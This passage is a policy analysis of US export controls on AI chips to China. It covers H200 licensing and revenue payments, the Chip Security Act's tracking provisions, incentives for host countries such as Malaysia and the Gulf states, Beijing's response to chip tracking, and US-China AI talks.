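Policy on direct sales to China changed even faster. In April 2025 the government required a licence for Nvidia's H20, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July it agreed to grant the licences, though the H20 was no less useful in a supercomputer than it had been in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets, whose export China had restricted. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from such sales to China.

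The H200 has more than six times the H20's peak processing power. Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that companies could sell it to China in return for a 25 per cent payment to the government, as JD Supra recounts. BIS issued the rule for these sales on 13 January 2026. Officials now review each licence application individually instead of presuming they will refuse it. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), the rule covers chips that are already on sale in the United States and have a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. The H200's TPP of about 15,800 is under that limit, while the B200, also made by Nvidia, is well above it at about 36,000.

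The seller must show that American customers still have enough chips, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product. The Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) adds that only exports from the United States get the easier treatment. Officials still presume that they will deny a licence for any later transfer within China, so a buyer would need another licence to resell the chips there lawfully, and probably wouldn't get it.

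The route also lets the government collect its money. The chips go from Taiwan to the United States, which charges a 25 per cent tariff on them, and then to China, according to Mint. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains the detour.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said selling H200 chips to China would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Trump said the sales would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Officials also argued that Nvidia should be able to compete with Chinese chip makers, and that the H200 was too far behind Nvidia's best products to put China ahead.

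The government then cleared nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to a House committee finding reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. That is more than six times CNAS's estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. Some were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. Reuters reported that a blacklisted Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October, so the screening seems to have failed at least once.

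Far fewer chips reached China than Washington approved, mainly because Beijing held them up. As early as January, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Nvidia stopped the remaining sales in November.

If the aim was to protect Nvidia's market share, the policy achieved little. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to a Townhall article by Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman who opposes stricter controls. That growth came while Washington was approving the sale of hundreds of thousands of American chips. Huawei's sales might have grown faster without the approvals, but even with a US licence, Nvidia can't win back customers whom Beijing has told to buy Chinese chips.

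### What a payment per chip changes

At $30,000 each, 900,000 chips would cost $27 billion and bring the government $6.75 billion, which is 35 times BIS's 2025 budget. The money goes to the Treasury, so approving more sales doesn't increase the bureau's budget. But BIS officials' political superiors can present every refusal as lost income, which makes a refusal harder to defend.

Even the full $6.75 billion would be only about 0.1 per cent of the federal government's annual revenue of more than $5 trillion, so the government is unlikely to have approved the sales for the money. The payment probably mattered more as an answer to critics who asked what the country was getting in return.

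A charge on lawful sales also gives the government a reason to catch smugglers, just as a tobacco tax gives it a reason to look for untaxed cigarettes. Each H200 that reaches China illegally costs the Treasury about $7,500. This helps less with Blackwell chips, which smugglers have the most reason to carry because no licence allows them into China. The charge also makes officials reluctant to ask whether a legal sale is dangerous.

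The country as a whole may gain much less than $7,500 from each sale. If an American cloud company would have bought the same chip at the same price, exporting it brings in no extra money. Nvidia couldn't pass the tariff on to its customers, so its shareholders would pay it. Exporting H200s makes more economic sense if buyers elsewhere want only newer chips.

### Who decides in Washington

The Commerce Department both promotes American exports and decides which ones to forbid. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saw merit in Jensen Huang's argument that Chinese companies should stay dependent on American chips, according to *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump's truce*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted to limit China's access. Unnamed officials told the Journal that Bessent and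 Rubio believed Trump agreed with the restrictions they had spent months preparing, until Huang called Trump and recommended that the H200 sales go ahead.

These officials were on the losing side and had reason to blame one phone call. But Trump's other decisions fit their account of his priorities. He wants a partnership with Xi Jinping, China's leader, and is due to host him at the G20 summit in Miami this month. He has held up $14 billion of arms for Taiwan. He also helped bring Huang back after Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value. A president who weighs chip controls against a trade truce and the stock market will sometimes loosen the controls, even if he accepts every estimate of chip smuggling.

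According to the committee's summary of testimony by Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, Kessler sent him Commerce's proposed conditions for the H200. Nvidia then collected comments from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others, and Teter presented them on a call with government agencies. The conditions were supposed to restrain the same companies that were suggesting changes to them. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, and The Straits Times says it is unclear whether Commerce accepted any of the changes.

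Commerce's change of course in November also came from outside the department. According to Eastland, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it to issue its rule on rented chips.

Members of Congress face the same trade-off but risk less. They don't have to negotiate with Xi or find another source of magnets, and voters rarely blame an individual senator when Nvidia loses a sale. They are also trying to write the controls into law so that a president can't bargain them away.

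### What the Chip Security Act requires

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025, and its sponsors have since rewritten it considerably. U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) is the original text, and U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) is the version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June 2026.

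| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after the bill becomes law | One year |
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | Any approved mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern" |
| Reports to BIS | Compulsory when a licence holder has credible information about diversion or tampering | Commerce may require them when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
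| Disabling stolen chips | Commerce must study ways to modify how they work | Nothing directs Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing |

The June text covers chips in BIS's main categories for advanced AI processors, and computers that contain them, if they are for data centres. It leaves out ordinary central processors, network switches and every chip inside the United States. A smuggler could therefore buy servers in California with chips that the Act doesn't require anyone to track, then ship them abroad under a false label.

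Commerce can choose a periodic audit or inventory at the customer's site, or a periodic statement from an American company (or another that Commerce considers reliable) that it still controls all the chips and can account for them. It can also choose the timed check against a landmark server, or any other method that gives "significant confidence". It may set different requirements for different regions and companies.

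This flexibility is sensible for a secure site with no internet connection, but it also lets a reluctant Commerce Secretary choose the weakest option. Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal background, correctly points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly had time to prepare dummy servers for a visit. An announced yearly audit could satisfy the Act and still fail to detect dummy servers.

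The reporting clause no longer obliges Commerce to require reports, which weakens it. But if Commerce does require them, a company may have to report a chip just because it has stopped responding, after a reasonable time for repairs. The original bill required a report only once a company had credible information, which gave companies a reason not to look for any.

The most useful part may be a little-noticed power for Commerce to keep a record of where each covered chip is and who uses it. Commerce could demand the necessary information from designers, server makers, sellers and even the companies that guard the buildings. This would amount to a chip registry, which the text allows but does not require Commerce to create.

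Under the clause on kill switches, nothing in this part of the law directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, though the clause doesn't forbid such mechanisms. The text also doesn't direct Commerce to require hardware changes for location checks. A licence that stops a smuggled chip from working would therefore need some other legal basis.

The Act also targets countries more than terrorists. A "destination of concern" is a country under an American arms embargo or any other country that the Commerce Department names. A check that only confirmed which country a chip was in would miss a theft if the chip stayed in that country, though an inventory would show the loss.

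If Trump signed the bill on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress a plan by late July 2027, publish draft regulations by late September and issue a final rule by the end of that year. It could then wait until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms, and another two years before requiring them. At Epoch AI's estimated smuggling rate for 2025, up to 240,000 H100-equivalents would be smuggled during the six months added by the longer first deadline, though even a good check wouldn't have stopped them all.

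### The way into the defence bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) shows that drafters had changed the deadline from 180 days to a year by July 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, shortly after the Super Micro arrests. In July, it and two related measures went into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news report on the senator's website.

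The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Commerce Department would also have to certify to Congress that exports of less powerful chips meet certain conditions before licensing them. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their companies' sales of chip-making equipment to China. If they refused, the United States would apply its own controls abroad.

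A separate bill to reward people who report smuggling passed the Senate in May 2026 but still needed a vote in the House, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would pay informants the same share of fines that the Securities and Exchange Commission pays.

Eastland reported on 4 December that all three chip measures had survived the last negotiations over the defence bill with minimal changes. Congress had not yet published or passed the final package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so it will probably pass this one. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants the military spending. That may be too strong, since Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, but Congress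 overrode him.

### The satellite precedent and other objections

Tiahrt, the former congressman, voted for the satellite controls of 1998 and now regards them as a mistake. Congress had learned that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, so it classed commercial communications satellites as munitions, under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then began selling satellites with no American parts and advertising them as free of those rules. Because the controls were written into law, officials couldn't relax them without Congress, and reform took nearly fifteen years.

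The comparison doesn't fit the Chip Security Act well. Satellite buyers in allied countries could avoid American licensing by buying from European companies that already made good satellites. A location check that takes a few milliseconds is a much smaller burden than a munitions licence, and a data centre operator in Malaysia who dislikes the check has no equally good alternative to Nvidia. That could change if Huawei starts to export good chips in large numbers.

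Tiahrt's objection applies more strongly to the MATCH Act. ASML expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China, so it would have a reason to stop using American parts if they brought it under American law. European leaders have already urged Washington to drop the measure. The latest version is slightly softer, because it would require equipment makers to get American permission to service restricted machines, whereas an earlier draft would have banned that work.

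Tiahrt's warning about writing controls into law applies to all three measures. The June text of the Chip Security Act partly addresses it by letting Commerce waive the requirements. Commerce must first find that the requirements put an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its other powers can't deal with competition from untracked foreign chips. It must also send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days before the waiver. A waiver would be much faster than waiting fifteen years, but a chip maker's lobbyists could also push for one.

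Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that a flaw in the mechanism could also expose chips in American government systems, because the same models are sold in the United States. Its most serious scenario, in which an attacker disables chips, relies on the original bill's required study of ways to modify them. The June text drops that study and doesn't require a kill switch, so the objection is now much weaker, though location data could still leak.

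The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him in technical discussions that the company could meet the mandates (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass, but his account is easier to believe because Nvidia launched a compulsory tracking tool two weeks later.

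*Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a lobbying page from the Center for AI Safety, answers the commercial objection by arguing that location checks would let BIS safely approve more exports. Without them, it argues, BIS must either restrict exports broadly and lose customers to China, or approve them and accept heavy smuggling. This is the best argument for expecting the security and export motives to favour the same policy. But under the June text, Commerce would only have to say whether it recommends looser controls for chips with good mechanisms, so exporters have no promise that tracking will get them a licence. The page also understates the competition by putting Huawei's capacity at only 200,000 AI chips a year, far below Tiahrt's figure for half of 2026.

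### Whether the pressure will last

Congress was interested in chip tracking before Nvidia's scandal, as the committee vote and the Senate text both came months earlier. Both parties supported the bill, so the Democratic takeover of Congress in January 2027 is unlikely to end that interest. But similar support in 2025 did not keep the GAIN AI Act in the final defence bill when Nvidia and the White House opposed it. It was only after Huang's admissions and a heavy defeat in the midterm elections that the White House signalled it would support some of this year's measures. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* asks whether this is a lasting realignment or a "scandal-driven spike".

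Congress's support for enforcement seems fairly stable, but support from the executive branch, which does the enforcing, depends on events. Between April and August 2025, the executive branch went from restricting sales of the H20 to taking a share of the revenue, although Congress had not changed the law. A better trade offer from Xi or a fall in Nvidia's share price could change its position again.

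A statute would make that only somewhat harder. Under the June text, Commerce would still choose the mechanisms and decide whether to require reports or build a registry. Suing Commerce for missing a deadline would also be difficult, because the text applies a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that exempts export-control decisions from most court review. Congress would have to rely on hearings, budgets and its power to hold up nominations, which it also uses for many other purposes.

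## Giving host countries and China a reason to cooperate

American law still applies to a chip abroad, but American police can't enforce it there. If servers go missing from a warehouse in Johor, Malaysian officers decide whether to look for them, and if the servers turn up in Shanghai, only China can seize them. Compute security therefore requires help from governments that may see little reason to enforce American rules.

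### Why a host would rather keep the chips

A host country earns much more from chips that stay than from chips that pass through. Suppose 10,000 H100s, worth $300 million, arrive in Malaysia. If they stay, renting them out at $3 an hour could bring in up to $263 million a year, and running them would use about $11 million of electricity. If a shell company resells them to China at a 28 per cent markup, as in one case Epoch AI lists, it makes $84 million before costs and probably dissolves before paying any tax.

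But the $84 million goes to a few people who know exactly what a customs inspection would cost them, while the loss is spread across everyone else and is hard to notice. Even if a trade minister has a good economic case for strict checks, the officers at the port may not carry them out.

Unlike smuggling, renting chips to Chinese companies keeps much of the money in the host country. Malaysia's trade minister said in 2024 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $2.1 billion on an AI hub there. A host government can agree with Washington about smuggling and still resent the American limit on Chinese renters, because it takes away paying customers.

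### Malaysia and Singapore

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia began requiring exporters to get a permit and give 30 days' notice before re-exporting American AI chips. Ten days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the United States was drafting limits on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Trump had also just threatened Malaysia with a 25 per cent tariff. American cloud companies had promised to invest about $17 billion in the country, and most of that investment would be worth little without chips. Malaysia got the tariff down to 19 per cent, and that October it signed a trade agreement in which it promised to align with American export controls.

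Malaysia didn't get a lasting exemption from American controls. The licence requirement of November 2026 covers Malaysia and four other countries, and exempts American companies instead of countries with good enforcement. This was understandable because Malaysia's checks were weak, but it gives other host countries little reason to improve theirs. Washington could instead promise to lift the requirement for a country once its import records match the chips in its data centres.

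Malaysia has also looked at alternatives to Nvidia's chips. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, then withdrew the statement within a day or so. Three thousand chips would not replace Nvidia's, but a host country with the option to buy some from Huawei can refuse American demands a little more easily.

Singapore's main reason to cooperate is to protect its reputation. Around a fifth of Nvidia's revenue was billed to Singapore in late 2024, but a minister told parliament in February 2025 that chips physically delivered there accounted for less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue. Multinational companies invoice through Singapore because they trust its courts and banks, and a reputation for smuggling would put much more business at risk than the chip trade.

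Later that month, prosecutors brought the first charges in the server case. They accused three men of lying to server makers about where the machines would end up, which is fraud under Singapore's own law. This let the government act while maintaining that it has no duty to enforce American export controls. The same approach should suit other neutral countries, but it works only if someone lied, so it doesn't cover sellers who knew where the servers were going and sold them anyway.

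### The Gulf and Taiwan

The Gulf states want very large numbers of chips. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary deal would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. At $30,000 each, they would cost $15 billion. If an Emirati company diverted 10,000 of them and sold them at a 28 per cent markup, it would make $84 million and put the country's whole allowance at risk. No other country could supply as many comparable chips, so the threat of losing American chips should give the Gulf states a strong reason to guard the ones they get.

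The threat has to be credible, though. The Emirates has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and an American president might hesitate to punish such an investor over a few thousand missing chips. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that Washington approved the first Nvidia sales under the deal after the Emirates produced plans for matching investment in America. If that is right, the Emirates got the chips partly in exchange for investment, and a host that can offer investment has less need to offer good security.

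Saudi Arabia's first large approval also came as part of a package. The Commerce Department cleared the chips for Humain in November 2025, the week the crown prince visited Washington. During the visit, he raised his country's investment pledge to nearly $1 trillion, and Trump named Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally. Saudi officials have a great deal to lose from a smuggling scandal, but American officials would also be reluctant to cause one by making smuggling public.

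Taiwan has the strongest motive of its own, because China's army, which might use smuggled chips, threatens to invade it. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and the chip maker SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies now need a permit to export to them. TSMC's silicon had earlier been found in a Huawei chip, which showed that a foundry's promise was not enough. Taiwan's server makers still profit from foreign orders, and one of them sent Malaysia the rack that later turned up in Shanghai, but the Taiwanese government's interest here is nearly the same as Washington's.

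A small country with a port and no data centres is the hardest to persuade. It has ordered few chips, so losing access to them would not hurt it, and its transit trade becomes more profitable each time a neighbour tightens its rules. Sellers would have to refuse to ship large orders to such a country until the buyer showed where the chips would be installed.

### How Beijing reacted to tracking

China is the hardest test of the claim that powerful states will want chip tracking, and its first public response was hostile. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20 chip. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and American AI experts' statements that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and hand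 over supporting documents.

Nvidia denied having any backdoor, and the regulator has published no evidence of one. But the regulator didn't need to find one to issue the notice. Americans were openly asking for chips that report their location, and some wanted chips that lock themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed both four months earlier, describing a chip that could detect that it had crossed an unauthorised border and disable its main functions. A Chinese security official who read that passage would have had good reason to worry about buying such a chip.

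When Nvidia released optional location software that December, Chinese officials warned the company against adding tracking features, according to Geo News' *New Nvidia software to help trace AI chips' location*. The software could not switch a chip off, so Beijing objects to mild forms of tracking as well as kill switches.

Security was probably only part of Beijing's motive. *Trump Says the US Will 'Referee' Nvidia's Chip Talks with China* (Alleyne, 2025) reports that after Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chip, citing security concerns. In September, Beijing told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. In November, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips.

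In January 2026, Reuters reported that China had given ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent conditional approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them. Officials would hardly have let the country's largest internet companies buy so many if they had believed the chips were full of backdoors. China seems to be rationing American chips instead. State projects have to buy from Huawei, which gives it a guaranteed market, while private developers get some American chips when Chinese ones are too scarce or too slow.

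In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He thought China was probably many years behind with its own chips, though he has an interest in saying so.

Industrial policy has also made Beijing an occasional ally against smuggling. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Chinese customs had sent teams to major ports to enforce China's ban on Nvidia's China-only chips, and had widened their checks to include smuggled advanced chips. Chinese officers trying to protect Huawei's sales can therefore end up looking for the same shipments as American officials trying to keep Blackwell chips from the People's Liberation Army. But Beijing can stop these checks whenever Chinese developers run short of chips.

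### Chips that only China can secure

Huawei's production has grown quickly. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Todd Tiahrt gives a figure of 572,000 for the first half of 2026, and at that rate Huawei would make about 1.1 million a year. Huawei's 910C has about four-fifths of an H100's peak speed, so even if every chip were a 910C, a year's output would equal roughly 900,000 H100s. That is under 5 per cent of the world's present stock.

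Huawei matters much more inside China. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, to take nearly 80 per cent of the country's AI server market in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). TrendForce expects the foreign share to fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent.

Nvidia's tracking tool can't monitor those chips, and American officials can't stop them at a border. If 1 per cent of a year's output went missing, about 11,000 chips would be lost. A Huawei 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen hold about 2 terabytes, which is enough to run Kimi K3 if someone gets the software to work. The missing chips would make about 700 sets of sixteen.

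This makes Hendrycks's argument more important than it was in March 2025. When China ran mostly on American chips, the US government could hope to track at least some of them. Now, if a terrorist group steals chips in China, the chips will probably be Chinese, and only the Chinese government is in a position to notice the theft.

Beijing already has some of the tools it would need to keep track of AI chips. Chinese cloud companies verify their customers' identities. In May 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a plan to put idle computing capacity to use by connecting the country's computing centres, with standard identifiers for computing resources by 2026 and a national network of public computing power by 2028. The identifiers describe services rather than individual chips, but knowing what each public data centre can supply would give the government part of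 the information it needs to build a register of chips.

Chinese officials have also described the danger much as Hendrycks does. The country's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025 under the internet regulator's guidance, warns that extremists and terrorists could use AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it lists attacks on computing infrastructure among the risks. Its remedies mostly concern data, models and the people who run them. It doesn't require owners to report stolen chips or prove that old ones have been scrapped.

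So China has a motive and much of the administrative system it would need, but it has not announced the policy we would expect if the 2025 claim were true. It may have unannounced arrangements for military and state sites, since a register kept from foreigners would be hard for them to find out about.

### Three requests to a rival

People who say that China would or wouldn't accept compute security often mean different things by it. Accepting it could mean that China secures its own chips, lets outsiders check that it has done so, or uses American chips that Washington can track.

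China's strongest reason to cooperate is to keep AI chips from terrorists. It would have to pay for inspections and records, but its police already monitor far less dangerous goods, and a bioweapon released in Chengdu would kill Chinese people whichever country's chips had helped to design it. China is less certain to help keep chips from rogue states. It voted for United Nations sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017, but in 2024 it abstained when Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored them. Beijing may be fairly relaxed about some of its chips reaching North Korea.

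Letting outsiders check is a bigger concession, because an inspector who counts chips also learns where China's computing power is. Yet Beijing has accepted some inspections when it had something to gain. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a government blocked an end-use check for 60 days, the company could go on a list of buyers BIS couldn't verify, and after another 60 days on the Entity List. By December, China's commerce ministry had let BIS complete enough checks to take about 25 Chinese companies off the first list. But those companies wanted American goods, and the threat would matter less to a data centre that buys only from Huawei.

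China has the least reason to accept chips that Washington can track. It would gain faster chips, but a potential enemy could locate them and might one day be able to disable them. The United States would be very unlikely to accept the same terms from China, since it has spent years removing Huawei's equipment from its telephone networks.

The table gives each choice a payoff in points, chosen only for illustration. As in the earlier example, China gains 3 points if its rival secures its chips, and securing its own subtracts 2. But securing its own chips now also brings China a direct benefit of 3 instead of 1. Admitting inspectors subtracts a further 2. Getting better chips adds 1, and letting Washington track them subtracts 5.

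| China's choice | China's payoff if the US secures its own chips | China's payoff if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 3 | 0 |
| Secures its own chips | 4 | 1 |
| Secures them and admits inspectors | 2 | −1 |
| Secures them and also uses chips that Washington can track | 0 | −3 |

In the strongest version of Hendrycks's argument, securing its own chips is China's best choice whatever the United States does, so China doesn't have to trust the United States or even know its choice.

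The United States might threaten to stop guarding its own chips unless China admits inspectors. China would then get 2 points with inspectors and 1 point without, so it should admit them. But if the United States also benefits on balance from guarding its chips, it would keep doing so whatever China did, and China would know that. The threat therefore gives less leverage when each side is easier to persuade to secure its own chips. China would need some other reward for admitting inspectors, such as lower tariffs or better chips.

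If China's direct benefit is only 1 point, as assumed earlier, it won't secure its chips on its own. A deal in which both sides secure their chips and admit inspectors would bring it 1 + 3 − 2 − 2 = 0 points, the same as no deal. Inspections would have to become less burdensome for China before a deal was worth having, perhaps through a method that confirms the number of chips without revealing where they are.

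### What the two governments have discussed

China and the United States now have official talks on AI. They held their first dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, says that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it and agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi endorsed the channel at their Washington summit later that month.

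Chips were largely absent from the summit. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his side had taken export controls that concern national security "off the table" in that week's trade talks. China's list of eight results from the summit didn't mention them either. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Korea Times that this was strange, because Xi had regularly raised export controls with President Biden. He thought China had grown more confident in its own chips.

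On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US released its rule on rented chips, and the next day China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the Chinese account of the meeting called for coordination on AI safety and did not mention chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* adds that the scope of the incident channel was still unclear.

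The meeting's most concrete result was an understanding that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described it on television the next day, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included it. A second round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, but by early December neither side seemed to have published an account of that round.

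That week, Trump told Fox News that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

The incident channel could still be useful for compute security. If thieves took 2,000 chips from a warehouse in Guangdong, China could warn other countries to watch for their serial numbers, much as governments report stolen nuclear material to the IAEA. The two governments would only have to agree that a large theft counts as an incident, and neither would have to reveal where its other chips were.

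Unofficial meetings may be the best place to try out the idea. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes how American and Chinese experts discuss AI at private conferences, which their governments can use to test proposals. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, says years of such talks made possible the two countries' 2024 agreement that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

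### Whether controls on China destroy the common interest

Critics of the 2025 claim can argue that the United States is undermining it. American officials say they want to keep chips from terrorists, but they use the same licences, inspections and location checks to keep chips from China. China therefore has good reason to see any chip security proposal as a way of holding it back, even if the proposal would also make China safer.

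Export controls may also make China less willing to count the AI chips it has. A Chinese company with smuggled Blackwells has broken no Chinese law, but if it listed them in a national register that leaked, the US government would have the chips' serial numbers and a reason to blacklist the company. Its managers would probably lobby against the register or leave the smuggled chips out of it.

The dispute can also spread beyond chips. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported in November that the suspension was due to expire at the end of the month. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Beijing wanted above all to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". A government with that priority will negotiate over which chips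 it can buy long before it discusses how to secure them.

China can reject every American tracking tool, retaliate against every export control, and still secure its own chips because it doesn't want terrorists to have them. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that deterrence between great powers works only if extremists and reckless regimes don't acquire large numbers of chips, which gives China a reason to secure them even without goodwill.

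China's nuclear history gives the reply some support. Beijing once denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a superpower plot, and it helped Pakistan build a bomb. It joined the treaty in 1992, three years after the United States imposed an arms embargo that is still in force. In 1997 it promised not to begin any new nuclear cooperation with Iran. A few months later, a 1985 agreement allowing American companies to sell China reactor technology finally took effect. So China accepted limits on proliferation while the United States was withholding other technology from it.

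But it got American reactor technology in return, just as Russia got American money under Nunn–Lugar. With chips, the reward China might want is the very technology that the controls are meant to withhold. China may also no longer need Blackwells by the time Trump is ready to sell them.

The reply also applies only to the first of the three requests. It gives no reason to expect China to allow inspectors in its data centres or location software on its servers, which American officials would need before they could rely on China's security. Without them, the officials would have little more than satellite pictures and spies to go on, and would have to hope that China was guarding its chips well.

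The US government hasn't set much of an example either. The June text of the Chip Security Act leaves out every chip inside the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is. If great powers secure their own chips out of self-interest, the government should also want to know where the chips at home are, but it has been much keener to track exported chips.
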